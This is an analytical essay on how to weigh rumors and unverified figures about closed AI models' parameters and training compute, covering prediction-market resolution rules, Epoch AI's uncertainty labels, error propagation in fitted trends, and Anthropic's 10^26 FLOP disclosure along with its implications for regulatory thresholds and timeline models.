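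A company's denial is evidence against a claim as long as the company is more likely to deny false claims than true ones. Some people ignore denials because companies have a motive to lie, and a few treat them as proof that the rumor is true, but both reactions can be mistaken. If a company denies 60% of false figures and 20% of true ones, a denial is three times as likely if the figure is false, which would reduce the 28% probability in the example to roughly 12%.

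The forecaster also has to check what the company denied. A spokesperson who calls a figure of 5 trillion parameters "inaccurate" would be right if the model had 4.6 trillion, and perhaps even if it had 5 trillion in total but the spokesperson meant active parameters. Altman dismissed the Orion story, but he was right only about the date. A denial that offers an alternative ("it's under a trillion") deserves more weight than a general one, because the speaker has said something that could later prove false.

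### Questions that a rumor can settle

Forecasting sites have run many questions about facts that AI companies keep secret. On Metaculus people submit probabilities, and on Manifold they bet play money. Somebody then has to resolve each question, which means declaring the outcome. When the developer publishes nothing, the result depends heavily on the question's wording and on who resolves it.

Two Metaculus questions asked how much compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4. The site resolved Tamay's *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022) at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2023. OpenAI hadn't published a figure, so this must have been an outside estimate. But the site resolved Barnett's *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used* (2022) as ambiguous in January 2025. The community's forecast on that second question was 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a fifth of the figure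 used to resolve the first. Someone who entered the community's forecast on both questions would have been far too low on the first, and the second would not have been scored.

Metaculus' question *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many parameters will it have* also resolved as ambiguous. By then, the combined prediction of 70 forecasters had a median of 1.77 trillion parameters, with half of its probability between 1.68 and 1.85 trillion. That range is far too narrow to reflect what they believed about an undisclosed number, unless they were almost sure the 1.8 trillion rumor was true. They were probably predicting which figure Metaculus would accept.

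The rules of some questions let press reports settle the answer. *The market moved*, on the website Orrery, describes a Polymarket question on whether GPT-4 has at least 500 billion parameters, to be settled by a "consensus of credible reporting". The page lists a price of 50 cents and no trading volume, so the price is not evidence of anything. Manifold's *How many parameters does the OpenAI Sora model unveiled in February 2024* allows "reliable media reports" to settle the size of OpenAI's video model, and the question's creator decides which reports are reliable.

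Under such rules, a rumor can determine how a question about it resolves. A newsletter publishes a figure, several news sites repeat it, the question's creator counts the sites as a consensus, and later writers cite the result as confirmation. In the worked example, the forecaster gives a 41% chance that the model has more than 3 trillion parameters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the creator will accept reports of the 5 trillion claim, and that the truth will otherwise come out. The question then has a 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.41, or 88%, chance of resolving yes. A trader can therefore sensibly pay 85 cents for a yes share, but it would be a serious mistake to read that price as the probability that the model is that large.

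This may have happened with Manifold's *Is GPT-4 a mixture of experts?*, which had 131 traders. Its creator once reopened it because OpenAI hadn't confirmed the design. One trader suggested that the story could be a trick to mislead rival labs, while another quoted SemiAnalysis at length to show that a dense model of that size would be too slow. The market later resolved yes on March 19, "based on this", with a link that probably led to Jensen Huang's keynote remark about a "GPT-MoE". Many people took the remark to mean GPT-4, as Windows Report notes. If Huang was repeating the rumor, the market was resolved on the basis of the rumor itself. The answer may well be right anyway, because the argument from speed doesn't depend on the keynote.

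A forecasting question's own text can also spread a rumor. Manifold's *Which LLM has more parameters?* (2025) compares GPT-4.5 with Grok 3. Its AI-generated description says GPT-4.5 "has been confirmed" to have about 12.8 trillion parameters, but OpenAI did not confirm this. The creator warned that the description might not be trustworthy and guessed about 4 trillion for each model, but also listed GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20 billion, the figure from the withdrawn CodeFusion paper. The question is to resolve when the answer is "generally well known", so it could resolve on a widely believed mistake.

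### Better resolution rules

The most direct remedy is to specify which evidence counts. Manifold's market *Will GPT-5 have over 1 trillion parameters?* counts only disclosures from OpenAI, Microsoft, their executives, or employees who worked directly on the model. Journalists can relay these disclosures, but rumors don't count. The rule doesn't define a parameter, though. When a trader asked how to count parameters in a mixture-of-experts model, the market's creator replied that whoever reported the number would decide.

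Strict evidence rules may leave a question open for years. The creator plans to wait until 2030 if OpenAI discloses nothing. Manifold's *Is GPT-4.5 the base model for o3?* requires an official statement and runs to 2031. In the comments on Manifold's *Will GPT-5 have fewer parameters than GPT-4?*, a trader asks whether the market will ever resolve. That market's description also refers to OpenAI's next big model "whatever its called", which could mean GPT-4.5, and its creator has deleted their account.

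To avoid endless waiting, a site can set a deadline and cancel the bets or leave the forecasts unscored if no acceptable evidence appears by then. But the price then reflects only the cases in which the developer discloses the answer. Suppose the developer in the worked example would publish the size 20% of the time if it were above 3 trillion and 10% of the time if it weren't. Among the cases that count, the chance of a size above 3 trillion is (0.41 × 0.2) / (0.41 × 0.2 + 0.59 × 0.1), or 58%. A careful trader who believes the probability is 41% would therefore pay 58 cents. The 93% on the GPT-5 market could be similarly distorted.

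Another solution is to name a fallback estimator. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The organizers will use a developer's statement first, then Epoch AI's estimate, and will consult experts if both are missing. They will also void the question if it turns out that a model published before the question opened had already passed the threshold.

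These are good rules, but they ignore Epoch AI's confidence ratings, so a speculative estimate counts as much as a confident one. Some of the estimates are very rough. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP based on benchmark scores and labels the figure low-precision. If a question with a threshold of 10^25 used that estimate, forecasters would be predicting Epoch AI's judgment, which is fine as long as nobody later quotes the result as a fact about Claude.

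Ranges prevent the false precision that yes-or-no thresholds and exact figures encourage. Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* uses ranges about a factor of three wide, which suits the accuracy of outside estimates. Its ranges overlapped at first, and the creator changed them after a trader pointed this out. Another trader then sold because the options had changed meaning since the purchase. Ranges also have to split the plausible sizes into separate options. The Sora market has seven ranges below 1 billion parameters and only one above, where traders put 91%.

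Small changes in a question's wording can matter as much as the evidence rule. Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance to Barnett's *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (2020), which resolved yes in March 2022. A companion question about a dense model of that size stood at 15%. For disputed cases, *Long list of AI questions* suggests a "resolution council", a group that agrees to investigate and decide how the question resolves. Council members can weigh evidence better than a rule written years earlier can, but they read the same rumors as everyone else, so they should record the basis for each piece of evidence.

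For Heron, the invented model from earlier, a reasonable question might be: "How many total parameters does the first public version of Heron have: under 1 trillion, 1 to 3 trillion, 3 to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion? Only published weights or a named statement from Alder will count. A figure on a boundary belongs to the higher range. If neither exists by December 31, 2027, we will annul the question." A second question could ask whether Alder will disclose the size by then. Metaculus' *When will credible sources reveal the existence of something similar to DALL-E* (2021) asks about disclosure, so a press report is the right evidence for it.

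### Logging and scoring forecasts

A useful log has a row for each claim, filled in before the answer is known. Each row records the claim as a testable sentence, its earliest known source, the prior and its basis, r, the assumed errors of informed and uninformed sources, the resulting probability, and the evidence that will settle the claim. If there is also a public question, the forecaster should record both the probability that the claim is true and the probability that the question will resolve yes. These were 41% and 88% in the example, and someone who logged only the second could later mistake it for a belief about the model.

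The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast whether the model in the example has more than 3 trillion parameters. One ignored the claim, one used the two-state model, and one assumed the source was informed.

| Forecast | Score if the model has 1.8 trillion | Score if it has 4.7 trillion | Average if 41% of such models exceed 3 trillion |
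|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 0.19² = 0.04 | (1 − 0.19)² = 0.66 | 0.29 |
| 41% | 0.41² = 0.17 | (1 − 0.41)² = 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 97% | 0.97² = 0.94 | (1 − 0.97)² = 0.00 | 0.56 |

The two-state forecast gets the best score only on average, not in either case, and only if 41% is about right. If the true chance is p, a forecast of f has an average score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f². This is lowest when f equals p, so nobody can expect to gain by exaggerating.

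One result is therefore weak evidence about a forecaster's method. A forecaster whose 70% forecasts come true only 60% of the time would need about 140 settled cases to have a good chance of noticing, and no one will collect that many on the sizes of closed models. It helps to log claims that settle quickly, such as launch dates and prices, and claims about models whose developers plan to release the weights. Results on these claims can reveal general overconfidence, but not whether r is right for secret sizes.

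Claims that are never confirmed or refuted should stay in the log without a score. The best current estimate is not a safe substitute for a confirmed answer, because it may rest on the rumor being scored. For example, a forecaster who scored claims about GPT-4's size against the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion parameters would give top marks to everyone who had believed the leak.

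## Using unverified figures in training compute estimates

A forecaster can log an unsettled claim without scoring it, but someone building a dataset of training compute has to enter a value or leave the model out. If they include the model, they can enter an uncertain figure with a label showing how far off it might be, or impute a value, which means calculating it from something else, such as the model's cost or test scores.

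### What disappears without closed models

Leaving out models whose training compute is uncertain removes most of the frontier, even if it looks cautious. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 has 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made 19 of them, and Epoch AI doesn't rate its compute figure for any of the 19 as high-precision. For eight of the 19, it gives no figure, only a judgment that the model is probably above 10^25 FLOP. Keeping only the models with high-precision figures would leave nine of the 33.

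The missing models aren't a random sample, so leaving them out also changes the trend. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, but the earliest model with a high-precision figure is Inflection-2, which the startup Inflection AI released eight months later. A reader of the shortened list would conclude that nobody had crossed 10^25 FLOP before then.

Even a high-precision rating doesn't mean anyone has confirmed the figure. Epoch AI based its estimates for Grok-2 and Grok-3 partly on statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Its Grok-3 estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP is the largest on the list, so the top of the trend depends partly on sources who benefit from seeming to have a lot of compute.

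Imputing a value keeps the model in the dataset but requires an assumption. Comments from Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI turned this into a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and entered 3.4 × 10^25. For several other closed models, it imputed compute from benchmark scores. When it tested that method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2, an unusually efficient model, was too high by a factor of 4.6.

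### Epoch AI's confidence labels

Epoch AI's main dataset has three uncertainty labels, each defined as a 90% interval. The last column of the table converts each interval to a standard deviation, assuming errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Label | True value should lie within a factor of | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 0.29 |
| Likely | 10 | 0.61 |
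| Speculative | 31 | 0.91 |

Each model has one label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, and the label describes the most uncertain of the three. A model with a published parameter count can therefore be labeled Speculative because nobody knows its compute. A researcher who needs only parameter counts would lose good data by filtering on the label.

Epoch AI's confidence labels denote 90% intervals, so about one record in ten should fall outside its range if the labels are right. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* leaves out the 90% when it describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x", which makes the labels easy to read as guarantees. Epoch AI's *Changelog* notes that the group redefined the labels as 90% intervals at some point, so the labels in an old copy of the dataset may mean something slightly different.

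Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on secondhand reports about its chips and how long they ran. Epoch AI's documentation uses this estimate as an example of a "Speculative" entry. The interval around it runs from 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, almost a thousandfold range. The true uncertainty may well be smaller, but nobody outside OpenAI can show this.

People often reuse the GPT-4 compute estimate without its interval. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could do 23 training runs of GPT-4's size each month. If GPT-4 took three times as much compute as estimated, the number would be about eight. Comparisons between data centers would still hold, because the same error would affect each of them.

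Other entries also depend on the estimate for GPT-4. Inflection AI reported that Inflection-2.5 took 40% of GPT-4's compute. Multiplying that share by the GPT-4 estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives 8.4 × 10^24, which Epoch AI raised to 1.0 × 10^25 because the earlier and weaker Inflection-2 had used that much. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Opus 4 depends on a longer chain of inferences. Epoch AI reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was similar to GPT-4, that Sonnet 4 might be a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4 was larger again. An analysis that treats these entries as independent measurements will seem more precise than it is.

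### How errors in parameters and tokens combine

If the errors in active parameters and training tokens are independent, their squares add on a logarithmic scale. For active parameters known within a factor of a and tokens known within a factor of b,

compute is known within a factor of 10^√((log10 a)² + (log10 b)²)

With a = 2 and b = 3, this is 10^√(0.301² + 0.477²), or about 3.7. The estimate would be off by a factor of 6, the product of a and b, only if both errors were at their limits in the same direction.

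In the invented example of Heron, an outlet reported that the model has 90 billion active parameters. If that count is right within a factor of 2, and analysts put its training data at 20 trillion tokens, within a factor of 3, the rule gives 6 × (9 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13), or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 2.9 × 10^24 to 4.0 × 10^25. The chance that Heron is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 is then about 54%, so a dataset that simply marked it as "above" would leave out the nearly even chance that it is below.

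Errors are often correlated. For example, a source who wants a model to seem enormous may exaggerate both numbers. A correlation of 0.5 raises the factor from 3.7 to 4.8.

Errors in unverified figures sometimes cancel out, which can look like confirmation. An analyst might estimate total compute from a developer's chips, then divide by a plausible model size to get the number of training tokens. Recalculating compute from that size and token count will return the analyst's original figure, but this is not evidence that the figure is right.

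### How noise flattens a fitted line

Suppose a researcher plots test scores against the logarithm of training compute and fits a straight line. Random errors in the compute figures move some models too far to the right and others too far to the left, while their scores stay the same. This stretches the data sideways and makes the fitted line too flat. If the true values have standard deviation S and the errors have standard deviation s, then

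fitted slope = true slope × S² / (S² + s²)

The reason is that a fitted slope equals the covariance of compute and score divided by the variance of compute. Errors unrelated to anything else don't change the covariance but add s² to the variance, which pulls the slope toward zero. The next table shows how much of the true slope would remain if every model in a study had the same label.

| Label | Models of very different sizes (S = 1 order of magnitude) | Models of similar size (S = 0.5) |
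|---|---|---|
| Confident | 92% | 75% |
| Likely | 73% | 40% |
| Speculative | 55% | 23% |

The slope flattens most in studies of frontier models alone, because these models are close together in size and have the least certain figures. Simulating the uncertainty by drawing random values from each interval adds more noise, which flattens the slope further instead of correcting it. But the table assumes pure noise, and the errors of a careful estimator who leans toward typical values will flatten the slope less.

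In a plot of training compute over time, random errors in the compute estimates scatter the points but don't systematically change the slope of the trend line. A shared error that grows over time biases the slope. For example, if outsiders' estimates were right in 2023 but three times too high by 2026, real growth of 4 times a year would look like about 5.8 times a year.

Compute values imputed from benchmark scores distort studies of how those scores relate to compute. Suppose a developer has better methods than its competitors and reaches a certain score with 10^26 FLOP, while a typical developer would need 3 × 10^26. Imputation assumes typical methods, so it assigns this developer 3 × 10^26. A researcher comparing benchmarks with compute would then find no sign of the better methods. Each imputed point also makes the relationship look tighter than it is. The imputed values are still usable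 in a chart of compute over time, if the researcher allows for their errors.

### A rumored figure in a published study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked how much of the progress in language models came from more compute, from methods that all developers share, and from methods that individual companies keep to themselves. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and calculated compute with the rule of six.

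Mertens and colleagues took the parameter and token counts for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. The site's newsletter, The Memo, described CNBC's figure for PaLM 2 as confirmed. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are very uncertain, but argue that using them is better than leaving out important frontier models. As a check, they repeat the analysis without the 16 models.

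Sixteen models are only 2% of the data, but one of them is GPT-4.5, the highest scorer, and the main result compares it with the best early model, Llama 2 70B. The researchers measure the gain in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. From Llama 2 to GPT-4.5, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, a gain of 2.5. They attribute 2.9 to extra compute, more than the whole gain, with other factors partly canceling it out. In the rerun, DeepSeek-V3 takes GPT-4.5's place with a score of 73.2%, and the contribution of compute falls to 1.5. (The rerun's table still lists a total gain of 2.5, but the two scores imply about 1.8.)

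Compute is still the largest factor in the rerun, so the researchers conclude that their main finding holds. But the size of the effect depends heavily on one unverified entry. They put GPT-4.5's training compute at 10^27.6 FLOP (about 4 × 10^27), while Epoch AI estimates 6.4 × 10^25, about a sixtieth of that. In the study, each tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would contribute only 1.5 log-odds of the gain up to GPT-4.5. The study's finding that GPT-4.5 made unusually poor use of its compute would also disappear.

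Epoch AI's figure isn't a safe replacement here, because the group imputed it from benchmark scores. The researchers could have shown the result for several values of GPT-4.5's compute, which would have been more informative than choosing between including and excluding it.

The rerun also seems to have a problem unrelated to rumors. It lists DeepSeek-V3 at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches what the rule of six gives with total parameters. Using active parameters gives the correct figure, about 10^24.5. With that figure and the same slope, compute would contribute about 0.5 to the gain, less than the 0.7 that the researchers attribute to shared progress. This is only a rough check, because correcting other mixture-of-experts models in the data might also change the slope. Still, the conclusion that scale drives the frontier looks less secure than the rerun suggests.

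Noise may also affect another headline result, that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective over the period. This figure is 10^(0.692/0.789), where 0.692 is the improvement over time in log-odds and 0.789 is the slope before rounding. If the true slope were 1.0 and errors had flattened it to 0.789, the same improvement would amount to a factor of only 4.9. The slope is 0.47 among the major developers' larger models, compared with 1.10 among their smaller ones. Noisy figures for closed models would produce this difference, though extra compute may also in fact help larger models less.

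Excluding the 16 models with rumored figures barely changes the breakdown of how developers reached a modest score with less compute, because the small models in that comparison have published sizes.

### Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders an unusual chance to check their estimates. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that people had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, and that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, some much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, notes that Jared Kaplan repeated this in his post the same day. Both men have direct access to the facts, but they presumably relied on the same company records, so they count as one source. McCandlish added on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning,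 according to backslashN.

Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic first trained the Claude Opus 4 series with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times the ceiling. The next day Nesov changed several assumptions at once.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
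| Number format | FP8 | BF16 |
| Equivalent number of H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Compute by the rule of six | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

FP8 stores each number in 8 bits and BF16 in 16, and an H100 does about twice as many operations per second in FP8. Switching from FP8 to BF16 alone would have lowered Nesov's guess to 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, still above the ceiling, so Nesov also halved the number of chips. Anthropic didn't say which format its figure refers to, and the same number of operations takes about twice as much chip time in BF16 as in FP8.

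The revised guess fits the ceiling because Nesov chose the assumptions to make it fit, so the fit doesn't confirm them. Simply cutting off the earlier guess at the ceiling gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the earlier guess had a 90% interval of a factor of 3.7 either way, which implies about an 8% chance of a value below 10^26. Discarding everything above 10^26 leaves a median of 7.6 × 10^25, compared with Nesov's revised 7.3 × 10^25. The detailed assumptions may still be useful for estimating size, but the new compute figure comes almost entirely from the ceiling.

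Outside estimates may have run high partly because developers now get large improvements from reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a similar pattern, though Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the scores come from different test setups. An outsider who judged compute from ability would have assumed a much bigger pretraining run for each new model. Epoch AI had estimated that the reasoning training behind one version of o1 probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, yet that training raised the score on a hard science test from 48% to 77%.

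Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although outsiders also tend to assume that each flagship model takes more than the last. That comparison covers only the final training run. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher.

### Does the ceiling rule out a 5-trillion-parameter Opus?

Musk's posts from April implied that Claude Opus has 5 trillion parameters. If one eighth of those were active, Opus would have 625 billion active parameters, and by the rule of six 10^26 FLOP would be enough for

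10^26 / (6 × 6.25 × 10^11) ≈ 2.7 × 10^13, or about 27 trillion tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so 27 trillion is believable. The compute estimate depends heavily on the share of parameters that are active.

| Share active | Active parameters | Most training tokens under 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5 trillion | 3.3 trillion |
| 1/4 | 1.25 trillion | 13 trillion |
| 1/8 | 625 billion | 27 trillion |
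| 1/16 | 313 billion | 53 trillion |

The ceiling makes a dense model of 5 trillion parameters very unlikely, since nobody would train one on so little text, but it doesn't rule out a mixture-of-experts model of that size. The true limits are somewhat lower than those in the table because Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning took a third of the compute, the model with one eighth of its parameters active could have seen at most 18 trillion tokens.

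Under Nesov's assumptions, the disclosure counts slightly against Musk's figure. At 60 tokens per active parameter, 10^26 FLOP allows at most about 530 billion active parameters, or 4.2 trillion in total if one eighth are active. Nesov's revised guess of 450 billion active implies 3.6 trillion in total. But these ratios are assumptions about how Anthropic trains its models, and a developer could easily choose 40 tokens per parameter instead of 60.

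### Anthropic's interests and the missing figures

A company that claims to use little compute is also claiming to be efficient, which appeals to customers and potential hires. The figure also supported Anthropic's argument at the time. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's proposal that companies limit their models by pretraining loss, and Anthropic wanted the limits to depend on models' capabilities as well. If Claude's abilities come mostly from better methods, the case for rules based on a single measure of training looks weaker.

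Other facts make the statement more credible. IT之家 reports that McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage to publishing it. Anthropic has also recommended since June that rules for large developers start at 10^25 FLOP. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers because it thinks it trains more efficiently. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for this. The claim also came from named executives, and many employees would know if it were false.

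Anthropic's motives are more likely to have affected what it left out. It gave no figure for any particular model. "Most Claude models" could include small ones that nobody had estimated at above 10^26, though McCandlish said the group included some that had advanced the frontier. Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, could have used more without contradicting the statement. The statement also covers only models released in 2026, so it doesn't directly test Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, which came out in 2025.

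It is also unclear what Anthropic counted besides reinforcement learning. If it distilled a large model into a smaller one, the smaller model's total might leave out the compute used to train the large one. Nesov suspects that Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from Mythos 5. Generating synthetic data can also add a lot of compute. According to Epoch AI, it took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's small model phi-4.

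In a dataset, the disclosure belongs in a separate column, as an upper limit that probably applies. Entering 10^26 as the estimate for every 2026 Claude model would be wrong, since Anthropic said many used considerably less. A forecaster who is 80% sure that a certain Opus model is below the limit can put 80% of the probability on the part of their old range below 10^26 and 20% on the part above it.

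An estimate based on other estimates should be revised when they change. After the disclosure, Nesov cut a guess for Anthropic's next very large model, expected in 2027, from 6 × 10^27 to about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The old guess assumed FP8 and the new one assumes BF16, so chip time falls by less than a factor of four.

### Rules set at 10^25 or 10^26

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. When Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, it called 10^26 a starting point. By December, McCandlish was saying that relying on that threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover a hack involving OpenAI, which may be the same incident.

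This problem affects the EU's threshold of 10^25 less, because Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 series is still seven times that figure. Smaller Claude models may be close to the threshold, and Anthropic's disclosure doesn't show which side they are on, since a model below 10^26 can be above or below 10^25.

Bad outside estimates of training compute can mislead legislators choosing a threshold and agencies planning how many models they will have to supervise. They don't decide whether a rule applies to a particular model, because regulators can ask the developer for its own figure. Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a median of 81, by extrapolating from 296 entries in Epoch AI's dataset. If leading developers can build frontier models with less compute than those trends imply, fewer models than forecast may exceed the threshold, even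 though the models are no less capable.

Counting models above a compute threshold also tends to overstate their number when the compute figures are noisy. There are usually more models just below a threshold than just above it, so random errors move more models above the threshold than below it. If the number of models above a threshold falls by a factor of k each time the threshold rises tenfold, and the errors have standard deviation s in orders of magnitude, the count is too high by a factor of about e^((s × ln k)²/2). With k = 5 and every model labeled Likely, this factor is 1.6. Adding up each model's probability of being above the threshold is better than counting point estimates, provided that those probabilities account for how rare very large models are.

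Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the frontier and covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expect it to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This threshold would still require a compute figure for the largest run. In Epoch AI's 2025 list, the largest run was Grok-3's, and its estimate was based partly on Musk's statements. If that estimate were three times too high, the threshold would also be three times too high.

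If training a model took less compute, international agreements would also be harder to enforce. backslashN worries about a proposal called Plan A, which would make better training methods public on the assumption that authorities could monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, authorities would have to monitor smaller clusters, since 25,000 H100s could do that much computing in about four months at 40% utilization in BF16. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much compute each ability needs, and guesses that matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP even with the better methods of 2026.

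## Using unverified claims in timeline models

A timeline model projects data on past training compute years ahead. An error in an undisclosed figure can grow in the projection, cancel out or make no difference, depending on how the model uses the figure.

Many timeline models measure progress in effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If a developer learns to get the same result with a third of the operations, its effective compute triples even if its physical compute stays the same.

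### Inputs that rest on secret facts

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a two-step model. It simplifies a larger one by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027.

speed of algorithmic progress = (speed-up of researchers)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

speed of AI progress = 2/3 × speed of algorithmic progress + 1/3

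A speed of 1 is the pace without AI help. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so doubling researchers' speed less than doubles algorithmic progress. A third of total progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't speed up.

To get dates, a forecaster also needs growth rates and a starting point. Nearly every input depends on something AI companies keep secret.

| Input | Value | Basis |
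|---|---|---|
| Growth in frontier training compute | 5 times a year since 2020 | Estimated, partly from claims about closed models |
| Algorithmic progress | 3 to 4 times a year | Estimated by outsiders, guessed by one executive |
| Algorithms' share of AI progress | Two-thirds | Guessed |
| Exponent for researchers | 0.55 | Guessed, with 0.3 to 0.7 plausible |
| Speed-up of Anthropic's researchers, spring 2026 | 1.55 times | Guessed, while Anthropic reported about 4 |
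| Lead of internal models over released ones | Weeks to months | Reported for a few models |

The compute figure comes from Epoch AI. The range for algorithms comes from three estimates compared in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is a gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year from the falling price of benchmark performance, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 in 2025. The estimates are close, but they measure different things, and Amodei may have known the published figures.

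"Algorithms" also covers better training data, which companies keep just as secret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

These inputs don't fit together well. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve three- to fourfold, algorithms account for only 41 to 46% of progress on a logarithmic scale. Greenblatt's two-thirds would require algorithms to improve 25-fold a year, or compute to grow much more slowly than Epoch AI estimates. Anthropic's December disclosure is evidence that the algorithmic share is high, at least at Anthropic, but it doesn't include a figure.

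The lead of internal models over released ones matters mainly if it changes. A constant lead of three months keeps the public record three months behind. But if the lead grows from one month to four over a year, the public sees only nine months of progress and underestimates the pace by a quarter. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's December charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the November model was well ahead of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

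### Dividing progress between compute and algorithms

Suppose tests show that models improved over two years as much as they would from a 100-fold increase in effective compute. A forecaster who thinks physical compute rose 10-fold would attribute the remaining factor of 10 to better algorithms. If a disclosure then shows that physical compute rose only 3-fold, the forecaster also has to raise the estimate for algorithms to about 33-fold, because 3-fold compute and 10-fold algorithms would explain only a 30-fold increase.

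Now suppose the next milestone needs another 1,000-fold rise. The disclosure can leave the date alone, bring it forward or push it back.

| What the model assumes about the future | Years to milestone if compute rose 10-fold | Years if it rose 3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Training compute stops growing, algorithms keep their pace | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| Compute rises 10-fold every two years from now on | 3.0 | 2.4 |
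| Compute keeps its past pace, algorithms improve only 10-fold every two years | 3.0 | 4.1 |

The first row doesn't change because the total pace is the same however the forecaster divides it. In the second row, money, chips or electricity run out, and only better algorithms can continue to drive progress. The limit is then less serious if the forecaster attributes a larger share of the pace to algorithms. The third row describes a company that has been using less compute than it could and has already ordered enough chips to catch up.

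The last row shows how the same news can lengthen a timeline. Perhaps steady progress accounted for 10-fold of the algorithmic gain, and the remaining 3.3-fold came from a one-time change, such as the introduction of reasoning models. In that case, if compute can't grow faster than it has, future progress will be slower than the forecaster thought.

The second row also assumes that algorithms can keep improving without more compute. They can't in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, where compute investment drives both compute growth and algorithmic progress. Algorithmic progress may also depend on compute because some methods help much more in large training runs, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Davidson gives a hypothetical mixture of experts that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times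 as efficient at 10^25. Gains like that would shrink if training runs stopped growing. Davidson expects the effect to be small, given how companies probably measure their progress, but calls on them to publish the data that would settle the question.

### The slowdown reports of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Its sources were unnamed OpenAI employees. Bloomberg soon reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had left the company that year, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued.

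Critics of the industry took this as confirmation that language models had reached diminishing returns. Altman replied that there was no wall. Others pointed to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released two months earlier, as a different route to better models.

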